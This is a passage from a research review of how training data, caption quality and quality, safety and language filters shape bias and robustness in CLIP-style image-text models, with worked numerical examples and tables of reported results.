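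Some of the abstract's other claims fit the main table. On the crime labels, a larger encoder reduced gender skew in both comparisons of CLIP models. Among OpenCLIP models, a larger encoder increased gender skew in three of four comparisons and race skew in all four. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs raised each kind of skew in three of four comparisons. But on PATA, the large encoder's gender skew fell from 3.10 to 1.24 with the larger dataset.

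A relative measure can also make a model look much more biased because it makes fewer mistakes. On FairFace, the large OpenAI model gave 13% of people a crime-related label and the large LAION model only 3%. The numbers of men and women are equal, so these rates and the skews in the table imply roughly the following:

| Model | Less affected gender | More affected gender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
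| OpenAI, large | 11.7% | 14.3% | 2.7 points |
| LAION-400M, large | 1.4% | 4.6% | 3.1 points |

The LAION model's skew is more than nine times as high as the other model's, but the difference between the genders in percentage points is almost the same, and the LAION model is much less likely to give either gender such a label. Which model is better depends on whether the ratio between the groups matters more than the number of people wrongly labelled.

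The comparison also has only one trained model for each combination of data and encoder, so its error margins don't include variation between training runs. The results show that models trained on two collections of the same size can have different biases, but the collections' ranking might change with a second pair of models. Ghate and colleagues' coefficients for OpenAI and LAION, 0.351 and 0.333, are not evidence that either source is more biased in general.

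### How filtering could help with backgrounds but not with people

Neither study isolates filtering, but filtering could have both effects. When a filter such as CLIP score removes mismatched pairs, it strengthens the link between a word and the thing it describes, and also between that word and anything that usually accompanies the thing in well-matched pairs.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 images captioned "cow", 600 show a cow, 540 of them on grass and 60 on sand. The other 400 show empty green fields. Grass therefore appears in 94% of the images and a cow in only 60%, so the caption is more closely associated with grass than with the animal. If a filter removes the empty fields, every remaining image shows a cow and 90% show grass. Filtering thus strengthens the association a model can learn between the word and the animal, and weakens the one between the word and grass.

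Suppose the pool also has 1,000 images of single people captioned "nurse". Of these, 600 show nurses, 480 of them women, and the other 400 show people who are not nurses, half of them women. A perfect filter would remove those 400. This would raise women's share of the images from 68% to 80%, because the mismatched pairs had been diluting the association. If women make up half of all images, the pointwise mutual information between "nurse" and women would rise from $\ln(0.68/0.5)=0.31$ to $\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.47$.

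An imperfect filter could skew the data more. Suppose the CLIP model used for filtering associates nurses with women and scores half of the images of male nurses below the threshold. Women's share of the nurse images then rises to 89%. *Who's in and who's out?* audits CLIP-score filtering for such differences between groups.

Developers also have more reason to notice errors caused by backgrounds than to notice gender associations. Mistaking a cow on sand for a camel lowers a model's score on a recognition test, so someone who picks the filter with the best test results will tend to pick one that reduces such errors. This selection does nothing to remove a gender association, because a model that ranks female nurses above male ones can still label both correctly and score just as well on ImageNet.

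On this account, models trained on filtered data could both do better on UrbanCars and do worse on tests of social associations. The released models already allow a fairer test than either large study made. The CommonPool models include versions trained on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same architecture and the same number of training examples from the same pool. Both studies averaged over these models, but reporting each model's scores on UrbanCars and on social association tests would isolate the filter's effect. However, faces in CommonPool images are blurred, so models trained on them may respond unusually to clear photographs of faces.

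### Whether the encoder's bias reaches captions and answers

All three studies test encoders directly, so their results may not apply to captioners and assistants built on those encoders. Additional training could weaken an encoder's bias, leave it unchanged, or replace it with another.

Ramos and colleagues found no consistent connection between the bias of a CLIP model and the bias of a system built on it. They measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar accuracy, between 60% and 65%, but different levels of bias. They connected each encoder to the same language model, Phi-3, keeping both fixed and training only a small network between them to convert image embeddings into input for the language model. They trained every system on the same captions, questions and instructions, so the encoder was the only intended difference.

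For the encoders, the researchers measured differences in retrieval accuracy between groups and skew in search results. For the finished systems, they measured differences in the quality of captions and answers, and how strongly the outputs were linked to the demographics of the people in the picture. They calculated 28 rank correlations between the two sets of measures. Most were weak, and none was significant at the 5% level. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the system.

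Ten systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. Still, if encoder bias were the main cause of bias in the finished systems, some of the 28 correlations should have been much stronger.

Part of the difficulty may be that an encoder's bias varies with the content of the images. Ramos and colleagues divided a set of photographs from CC3M into groups with similar content, such as sports, music and guitars, and ranked the models by bias in each group. The gender bias ranking on watermarked images had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on all images, but the correlation was −0.01 for sports images and −0.12 for guitar images. One model was the fourth least biased overall but the most biased on images with guitars. An overall score may therefore not predict a captioner's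 bias on the particular scenes in its test set.

Another explanation, according to the researchers, is that training makes the systems alike. They compared which pairs of images each model represents as similar. Before the additional training, the average similarity between two models' patterns was 0.940. Afterwards, measured at the output of the connecting network, it was 0.994. They argue that all the encoders' outputs adapt to the same language model, which makes the original bias "largely irrelevant".

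The evidence does not support a claim that strong. If all ten encoders associate nurses with women, and all ten captioners then write "woman" too often for nurses, the bias has carried over completely, but the correlation would still be close to zero because it depends only on differences between the models. A high average similarity can also hide small differences that affect only some people.

The 29 CLIP models may well share biases, because they were all trained on subsets of LAION. The study varied the encoder's size, the amount of data and the length of training, but not where the data came from, so it can't show whether replacing a LAION encoder with one trained on DFN or WebLI would change the captions.

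Earlier research reviewed by Ramos and colleagues suggests that later training data strongly affects a system's bias. Wang and Russakovsky found that a vision model's original bias affected the final system only when the data for additional training was scarce or itself biased. Steed and colleagues found that in text models, bias in this later data had a stronger effect than bias in the original model. The captioners and question-answering systems learned partly from COCO photographs, which show more men than women, so they could have acquired some of their bias from those photographs regardless of the encoder.

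Researchers could test this more directly by building two systems that differ only in whether a known association has been removed from the encoder, then checking the captions for that association. This would work even if every ordinary encoder had the same bias, because the comparison would not depend on natural differences between encoders.

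## Training the same model on different collections

Researchers who train their own models can keep the architecture, loss and number of examples the same and change only the data. Any difference larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the data. Comparisons of released models, such as the regression by Ghate and colleagues, can't rule out other causes. Controlled training is expensive, so most of these experiments use between 100,000 and 15 million image-text pairs.

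Replacing one collection with another changes the images, the text and how they are paired. Pairing alone can create an association. For example, a collection might contain 100 photographs of men, 100 of women, 100 captions about pilots and 100 about nurses. Giving all the pilot captions to the men and all the nurse captions to the women creates a strong association between gender and occupation, while assigning the same captions at random creates almost none. Comparing a model trained on COCO with one trained on CC3M can show the combined effect of all three differences, but finding out which one matters requires changing them separately.

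### Same images, with and without captions

Classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, an attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether this advantage came from the captions, the contrastive loss, the prompts, the amount of data or the kind of data.

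They measured effective robustness, which compares a model with ordinary ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy:

$$R(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the other test set, and $\beta$ maps $\text{acc}_1$ to the $\text{acc}_2$ expected of an ordinary classifier. If an ordinary classifier with 75% on ImageNet usually gets 63% on ImageNetV2 and a CLIP model with 75% gets 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

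To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same images with ImageNet's labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's models. Initializing the CLIP model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

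They then took 15 million images from YFCC100M, a collection that does make CLIP more robust when it is trained on it. They trained an encoder on the images alone, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one category. The encoder reached 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. A more varied set of images therefore seems to explain most of CLIP's advantage.

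The text still affected how much the models learned. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 31.5% with the Flickr text and 50.5% with simple captions that only named the category. The finding that captions matter little applies to robustness in recognising objects. It would be a mistake to extend it to social bias, because a model can't learn to associate women with the word "nurse" if the word never appears in the captions.

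### Single sources and mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same image encoder on six sources: YFCC100M, LAION, CC12M, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps, a collection from Reddit. They used at most 15 million pairs from each. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and RedCaps gave the greatest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

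A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC100M and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Training on all 30 million pairs still gave a result between the two.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which a linear classifier has to separate two categories. Training data teaches it a direction $\theta$, while the ideal direction for test set $i$ is $\theta_i$. With plenty of data, its accuracy is

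$$\text{Acc}_i=\Phi\big(k\,q_i\cos(\theta,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $q_i$ describes how clear the test images are, and $k$ depends on the noise in the training data, the number of examples and the training method. For two test sets, it follows that

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_1)}=\frac{q_2\cos(\theta,\theta_2)}{q_1\cos(\theta,\theta_1)}$$

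More data raises both accuracies without changing this ratio, because $k$ cancels. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the mixture's ratio falls between the ratios of the two sources.

Social associations need not behave this way, because mixing can create one that neither source had. Here are two invented collections in which men and women are equally likely to be pilots:

| | Men who are pilots | Women who are pilots |
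|---|---|---|
| First collection | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Second collection | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Both together | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The mixture has equal numbers of men and women but an association bias of 0.09, because the collection with more men also has more pilots. Checking the sources separately before combining them would not reveal this bias.

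Adding images of a new kind can also introduce a spurious correlation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, started with captioned photographs and added clipart, paintings, sketches and other drawings in controlled combinations, while keeping the total size similar. They then tested the models on sketches of categories that the models had seen in photographs:

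| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| No drawings | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other categories on the list of possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of categories not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other kinds of drawing, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other kinds of drawing, and sketches of other categories on the list | 28.1% |
| Other kinds of drawing, and sketches of categories not on the list | 36.9% |
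| Other kinds of drawing, and sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

Including sketches in training helped by about 8 points when they showed things that were not possible answers, but hurt slightly when they showed things that were. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use style as a shortcut. If the only sketches in training show dogs and horses, the model treats being a sketch as evidence for "dog" or "horse" and mislabels a sketch of a cat. Partial coverage of a style can therefore be worse than none. Collections that show a group of people in only a few situations might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only image styles.

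Training on more kinds of images also helped ordinary classifiers, but CLIP did better throughout. Kempf and colleagues think its richer captions may be the reason, which complicates the earlier conclusion that captions contribute almost nothing to robustness.

However, changing the captions did not fix every problem with the images. CLIP recognised very simple drawings from the game Quick, Draw! 51% of the time for categories it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of the time for other categories. About half of the captions for these drawings named the style. Removing the style from all of them made the drawings' embeddings more like those of other images, but accuracy on categories the model had not seen in that style was still only 0.7%. The model still processed the drawings differently in its earlier layers.

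### Better captions for the same images

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) measured what captions contribute by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, a method that learns from images alone by matching altered versions of the same picture. They gave both methods the same image encoder and image alterations. After training, they froze each encoder, fitted a simple classifier to its output for each of 12 recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

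On COCO's roughly 120,000 images, SimCLR scored 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. Drawing a caption at random from each image's five at every step raised CLIP's score to 61.3%. With 100,000 images from CC3M or YFCC100M, the original captions did more harm than good:

| Training method | CC3M | YFCC100M |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, images only | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| CLIP, original captions | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, one machine-written caption per image | 53.7% | 54.8% |
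| CLIP, five machine-written captions per image | 57.8% | 58.8% |

SimCLR performed about equally well when trained on the images from either collection, so the 18-point difference between the CLIP models comes mostly from the text and how well it matches the images. Flickr users rarely describe what is visible in their photographs, and replacing their text with captions from the BLIP model raised accuracy by 20 points. On CC3M, whose filters had already removed most text that didn't describe the image, one new caption per image made almost no difference.

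Larger collections partly made up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at about 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on CC3M and 500,000 on YFCC100M. To reach the same performance as with COCO, CLIP needed about twice as many pairs from CC3M or five times as many from YFCC100M.

Santurkar and colleagues also varied how consistent and complete captions were. They generated captions from COCO's object labels, using either one name for each kind of object or randomly chosen synonyms, and naming either every object in the image or only some. Accuracy was 59.2% with complete captions and fixed names, 57.7% with incomplete captions and fixed names, and 56.6% with incomplete captions and varying names. Using five incomplete captions with varying names per image raised accuracy to 58.9%. A model may therefore learn less about an object that people call by several names, even if the object is common.

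These experiments measured object recognition, and captions that improve it could still strengthen a stereotype. A captioner that writes "man" whenever an image shows a pilot from behind would add that guess to the next model's training data. BLIP was itself trained partly on COCO. To test for this effect, researchers would need to train models on the original and rewritten captions of the same images, then compare the models' associations. Brown and colleagues' recent comparison used rewritten captions for every model, so it can't show what the rewriting changed.

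Another kind of bias is the tendency to recognise common things better than rare ones. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, trained CLIP on the captioned ImageNet images and varied how much of the Flickr text they included. With more text, accuracy rose and depended less on how often a category appeared in training.

Even with the least informative captions, CLIP favoured common categories less than an ordinary classifier did. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to CLIP's training in batches. A classifier compares each image with all 1,000 categories, but CLIP compares it only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs covers only about 600 categories, so a rare category is compared with fewer common ones. When they trained classifiers on a random selection of categories at each step, the difference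 mostly disappeared. The same number of examples per category can therefore lead to different biases depending on the training method.

Another experiment used images from LAION-400M that matched ImageNet's categories. These images were spread much less evenly across the categories than those in the captioned ImageNet set, and models trained on them favoured common categories more. Selecting the same number of LAION images to match the captioned set's category frequencies reduced this bias. This is direct evidence that imbalance in a collection causes imbalance in a model's predictions, at least for objects.

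### New images for the same captions

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate a new image from each caption in 2.8 million CC3M image-text pairs. They kept the captions but replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the original images with generated ones, and trained three CLIP models at each level with different random seeds.

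As the share of generated images grew, the models' ability to find the right image for a caption hardly changed. The gap in retrieval accuracy between men and women shrank, the gap between age groups grew, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the tests of CLIP showed no clear trend. Some were too small to show one. The CC3M test images included only 16 of people perceived as Middle Eastern, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 6 points.

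Captioners trained on COCO had similarly mixed results. Chen and colleagues hid the gendered words in each caption and measured how well a classifier could guess the person's gender from the rest. They subtracted the result for human captions to see whether the captioner had added to the bias. For one captioner, the score was 3.6 with the original images, 7.6 with a fifth of them replaced, and 2.2 with all of them replaced. Another captioner's score for skin tone rose from 1.1 to 3.1.

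Stable Diffusion's stereotypes can strengthen an association, but its blurred faces may make gender and age harder to learn, so the two effects may counteract each other. Better generators would remove the blur but not necessarily the stereotypes, so the smaller gender gap may not last. The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of the images, because generated images follow their captions more closely than web images do.

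### Gender-neutral captions as additional training

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) replaced gendered words in captions with neutral ones, a smaller change than rewriting the captions. For example, "a woman walking her dog" became "a person walking their dog". They tested this on LXMERT, which processes a picture and a text together, and on two newer models, ALBEF and BLIP, training each for one more pass through the altered data.

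| Model | Images in original training | Captions made neutral for additional training |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, first version | 180,000, including COCO | COCO |
| LXMERT, second version | CC3M | CC3M |
| ALBEF | 4 million or 14 million | COCO or CC3M |
| BLIP | 129 million | COCO |

The researchers gradually raised the share of neutral captions from 15% to 100% during this training, because they feared a sudden change would make a model forget what it had learned. They then trained the models on specific tasks, such as answering questions and finding images.

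Before fine-tuning the models on tasks, the researchers hid the gendered words in captions and had the models fill them in. They then compared the links between gender and common nouns in the models' answers with the links in the captions. The two original versions of LXMERT differ only in their training data. The version trained on CC3M reproduced the links in CC3M almost exactly, with an average difference of 0.001. On COCO captions, its links were weaker than those in the captions by 0.062.

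Additional training on neutral captions brought both versions of LXMERT closer to the data. For the first version, the average difference on COCO fell from 0.036 to 0.001. Because the original model had understated the links, the smaller difference means that the new model reflects the captions' bias more closely, not that it has less bias. Results for ALBEF varied with the collection. Positive and negative differences can cancel out in these averages.

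The models did choose neutral words more often after the additional training. The first version of LXMERT chose one about 37% of the time, up from 20%. Cabello and colleagues always counted a neutral word as correct, so a model could get a perfect score by answering "person" every time. This partly explains the new models' near-perfect scores at filling in the gaps.

The benefits were less consistent after the models were trained on specific tasks. For most models, accuracy on questions about images became more equal across male, female and neutral subjects, but the links between gender and answers weakened in some models and strengthened in others. On the GQA question set, for example, they weakened in the larger ALBEF and strengthened in BLIP. When researchers used a gender-neutral caption to search for images, every model returned about twice as many images of men as of women. The test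 set had 1.7 times as many images of men, which may explain most of that imbalance.

Some of the gains did not come from the neutral words. LXMERT's accuracy on a standard set of questions rose from 70.3% to 71.6%, but an extra training pass with unaltered captions produced most of the same improvement. Most results come from a single run. One version of ALBEF fell from 82.4% to 52.3%, close to chance, on a task that involves comparing two pictures, and fifteen attempts with different seeds didn't fix it.

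The intervention also does not change the images or most of their pairing with text. If 80% of the images captioned "nurse" show women, 80% still do after "she" becomes "they". Neutral captions weaken the link between the word "woman" and images of a hospital ward, but a model can still link the appearance of women with the word "nurse".

### Whether small runs predict large ones

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their results should hold for much larger models, because the amount of data cancels out of their formula. Experiments give this some support, though only for object recognition. CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer show the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other test sets as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million. Kempf and colleagues also got consistent results with collections from about half a million to 10 million pairs.

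Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They trained models on 1.4 billion image-text pairs from each of DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION. For DataComp and Re-LAION, they used 15 model sizes and training lengths from 1.28 million to 3 billion examples, while their DFN runs stopped at 300 million. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each run because settings that suit one amount of data can worsen a model trained on a different amount.

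They then fitted a curve to the lowest error reached with each amount of computing $C$:

$$\text{error}(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and $\alpha$ determines how fast the rest shrinks. The curves for two collections can cross, so a single comparison at small scale can mislead. If one collection gives an error of 40% that falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing, and another gives 45% that falls by a fifth, both reach 36% after one increase. After two, the second collection has the lower error, at 28.8% against 32.4%.

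Nezhurina and colleagues compared two training methods and found that CLIP was better in small runs, but MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions, overtook it in large ones. The ranking of the collections depended more on the task than on the size of the run. Models trained on DataComp were better at classifying ImageNet images than those trained on Re-LAION, while those trained on Re-LAION were about equal or slightly better at finding COCO images. Models trained on DFN were best at both.

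The curves predicted accuracy well. They predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 79.6% for a large CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion examples from DataComp, more than four times as many as in any run used for the fit. Gadre and colleagues had trained such a model, and it reached 79.2%. A series of small runs can therefore forecast the result of a large one, but comparing two small models of the same size doesn't show whether their ranking will hold at larger scales.

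Social bias might scale differently from accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on more data depended less on how common each category was, so a small training run could exaggerate this dependence. But the skew in crime labels usually grew with the amount of LAION data. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply at CLIP's original scale, which is about 130 times larger. Nezhurina and colleagues released their models, including copies saved during training, so others could measure how gender and race associations change with scale on three collections without training new models.

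A small collection has too few examples of rare words, even if its proportions match those of a large one. Suppose 70% of the images paired with a word show women. In a sample with only ten such images, the standard error of that share is about 14 percentage points, so 50% or 90% of them could easily show women. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about half a point. A model trained on CC3M, where "mehndi" barely occurs, is therefore almost no guide to what a web-scale model would associate with that word.

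## What quality, language and safety filters discard, and what models then lose

A filter only removes image-text pairs from a collection, so its effects are easier to isolate than the effects of switching to a different collection. Researchers can compare a collection before and after filtering and train models on both versions. They have found that two filters with the same purpose can have opposite effects on a model's gender bias, and that a filter can reduce one bias while increasing another.

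### How a CLIP score decides which pairs remain

CLIP-score filtering uses an existing CLIP model, usually one of OpenAI's, to keep only pairs whose image and text have similar enough embeddings. For LAION-400M, the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.3. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues instead kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, the resulting cut-off was 0.243 with a larger CLIP model and 0.281 with a smaller one, so a score of 0.26 would pass only with the larger model.

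The filtering model's score is meant to measure whether the text describes the image, but it also depends on what the model has learned. OpenAI's CLIP learned from English text, so it may score an accurate Thai caption as low as a wrong English one. Ranking the pairs by score doesn't solve this, because the Thai caption would still rank near the bottom.

### Who and what passes

*Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and calculated pass rates for different kinds of text, image and website. The overall pass rate was 30% by design.

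English texts passed far more often than texts in other languages. In a random sample of 100,000 texts, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. These figures imply that about 20% of the other texts passed, and that English made up about 57% of the filtered sample. Among common languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and rarer languages tended to have lower ones. Pairs from non-Western web domains were also less likely to pass. Language explains part of that gap, because the gap was smaller among English texts. Among those texts, some non-Western countries had high pass rates, though many still had low ones.

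Texts containing words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than texts containing other identity words. This may be because a photograph rarely shows someone's sexual orientation, so even an accurate caption that mentions it may match the image poorly. A model trained on the filtered data would still see fewer examples of these words.

Of the texts containing "woman" or "women", 61% passed, so words for women do not have low pass rates in general. The rate depended on the other words in the text. Texts with "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass if they also had a word for women than a word for men, while the opposite was true for "technology" and "career". A filter can therefore strengthen an association without changing how many men and women a collection contains.

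To examine the images, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000. About 11,000 images had exactly one detected face. Before filtering, 42.1% more of these showed men than women, and afterwards 63.9% more did. If $n$ is the number of images of each gender and $p$ the pass rate, the ratio after filtering is

$$\frac{n_{\text{men}}\,p_{\text{men}}}{n_{\text{women}}\,p_{\text{women}}}=\frac{n_{\text{men}}}{n_{\text{women}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{men}}}{p_{\text{women}}}$$

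The ratio rose from 1.421 to 1.639, so the pass rate for men must have been $1.639/1.421=1.153$ times the rate for women. The researchers report a difference of 3.8 percentage points between the two rates. Dividing 0.038 by 0.153 gives a pass rate of about 0.25 for women, which makes the rate for men about 0.29. For every 1,000 images of women, the numbers are:

| | Men | Women | Men per 100 women |
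|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,421 | 1,000 | 142 |
| Pass rate | 28.6% | 24.8% | |
| After filtering | 406 | 248 | 164 |

The same change looks smaller when measured as men's share of these images, which rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. If the target is equal shares, this raises representation bias from about 0.09 to 0.12. The difference in pass rates is over four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A second method of labelling gender in the same images gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

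The overall gap between men and women reverses with age. Among people who appeared to be under 20, images of girls and young women were more common and more likely to pass, while at older ages images of men were more common and more likely to pass. The researchers call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce. This fits their results for gender and language but not for race. White people appeared in about two-thirds of the images labelled for race, but their pass rate was lower than that of Black and Latino people, and only Asian people had a lower rate.

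### What a pass rate can't explain

All of these labels are guesses from appearance or from words in the text, and the software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The researchers also warn that images of different groups may come from different kinds of websites. If one group appears more often on sites that write careful alt-text, its images would pass more often even with an unbiased filter. Stock-photo sites, for instance, had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next.

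Suppose a share $q$ of a group's pairs have a good caption, and that the filter keeps a share $t$ of the good pairs and a share $f$ of the bad ones. The group's pass rate is then

$$p=q\,t+(1-q)\,f$$

The same gap in pass rates can come from a difference in caption quality or from a filter that keeps good pairs at different rates for men and women. Suppose the pass rates are 0.29 for images of men and 0.25 for images of women, and that $f$, the share of bad pairs that pass, is 5% for both. If the filter keeps 80% of good pairs for both, then 32% of the images of men and 27% of the images of women have good captions. If 32% have good captions in both groups, then the filter keeps 80% of the good pairs that show men but only 68% of those that show women.

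The collection ends up with a larger share of men whether the original captions are poor or the filter discards good pairs. Better captions would help in the first case, and a better filter would help in the second. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking people to judge the captions in a sample of rejected pairs.

### Removing sexual and violent images

Safety filters can also change the balance of men and women in a dataset, even though they don't target gender. In 2022 OpenAI described using image classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data. Most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules, because it had set the classifiers to catch nearly everything harmful even if that meant many false alarms.

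OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, that differed only in whether the data had been filtered. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men. OpenAI suggested that this bias may have arisen because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

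Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "man" would then make up 52% of their combined uses. That change is too small to turn a mixed set of CEOs into an almost entirely male one, unless the filters removed a much larger share of pictures of female executives than of women in general, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance. OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

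To correct the shift, OpenAI gave more weight in training to images of the kinds that the filters had made rarer. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, using equal numbers from each, and calculated the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

This ratio estimates how much more common such images are in the unfiltered data. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a dataset that had equal numbers of each. Dogs fall from a half to a third of the data, so their weight is 1.5, while cats rise to two-thirds and get a weight of 0.75. Each remaining dog then counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the balance. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned to recognise exactly which images the filters remove.

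The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%. After further training on the weighted data, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. But the weights only undo the filters' effect on the proportions. They don't remove the original skew towards male CEOs, and they can't restore a kind of image that the filters removed entirely. If the filters had removed every picture of women at the beach, the weights would only make the remaining pictures of women count for more. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions how some datasets depict women and the biases a filtering classifier may have learned.

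Even a strict safety filter can miss a lot. *Who's in and who's out?* examined about 4,100 texts that remained in CommonPool after such a filter, all from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or extremist. It found 211 sexually explicit texts. CLIP-score filtering removed all but 11 of them.

### Keeping only English captions

Many developers keep only pairs with English text. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what models lose as a result in *No Filter*, training SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI. One had only English pairs, another had pairs in all languages, and the third had the second version's pairs with the text translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples, with three models per version to measure variation between runs.

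| Accuracy on each test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
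| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |

Pouget and colleagues mostly compare English-only models with models trained on translated text, so their results combine the effect of the additional images with the effect of translation. Without translation, including all languages made no clear difference for household objects and raised accuracy on landmarks by only 2.3 points. Translation probably helps because the test labels are in English. An English-only model labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto, while a model trained on all languages identified it correctly.

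The largest gain was in predicting which country a photograph came from. The researchers tested this by fitting a simple classifier to the image embeddings, using ten example photographs per country. Translation made no difference, so the improvement must come from the additional pairs. It is less clear how much the gain matters, because an encoder could separate countries by the make of camera as well as by buildings or clothing, and identifying the country a stove is in doesn't help a model recognise it as a stove.

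On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly classified 29.9% of images from the poorest households, which have less than $200 a month, and 62.4% of images from the richest. Training on translated text from all languages narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for South America and Africa but fell for North America and Europe, so part of the change was a shift of errors from some regions to others.

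Not every international test can detect these differences. On XM3600, which has 100 images for each of 36 languages, the models matched images with English captions about equally well. After inspecting the images, the researchers concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

Including data from around the world need not lower ImageNet accuracy. A model trained on five English-only examples for every one from the full translated set scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only models, and 46.4% on landmarks, 2.6 points higher. Training first on the translated set and then briefly on English pairs also preserved ImageNet accuracy, with a smaller gain on landmarks. In the opposite order, English-only models caught up completely on landmarks after enough additional training on the full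 set, but their ImageNet accuracy fell to about 68%. These results, from Pouget and colleagues, conflict for landmarks with their argument that this order doesn't repair the damage from English-only training.

After a quality filter based on an image-text model had removed about 60% of the data, models trained on all languages still did better than English-only models on household objects and landmarks, and worse on ImageNet and COCO. The effect of the language filter therefore persists under a quality filter, but the experiment does not show what the quality filter does by itself.

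### Quality filters with the amount of data held fixed

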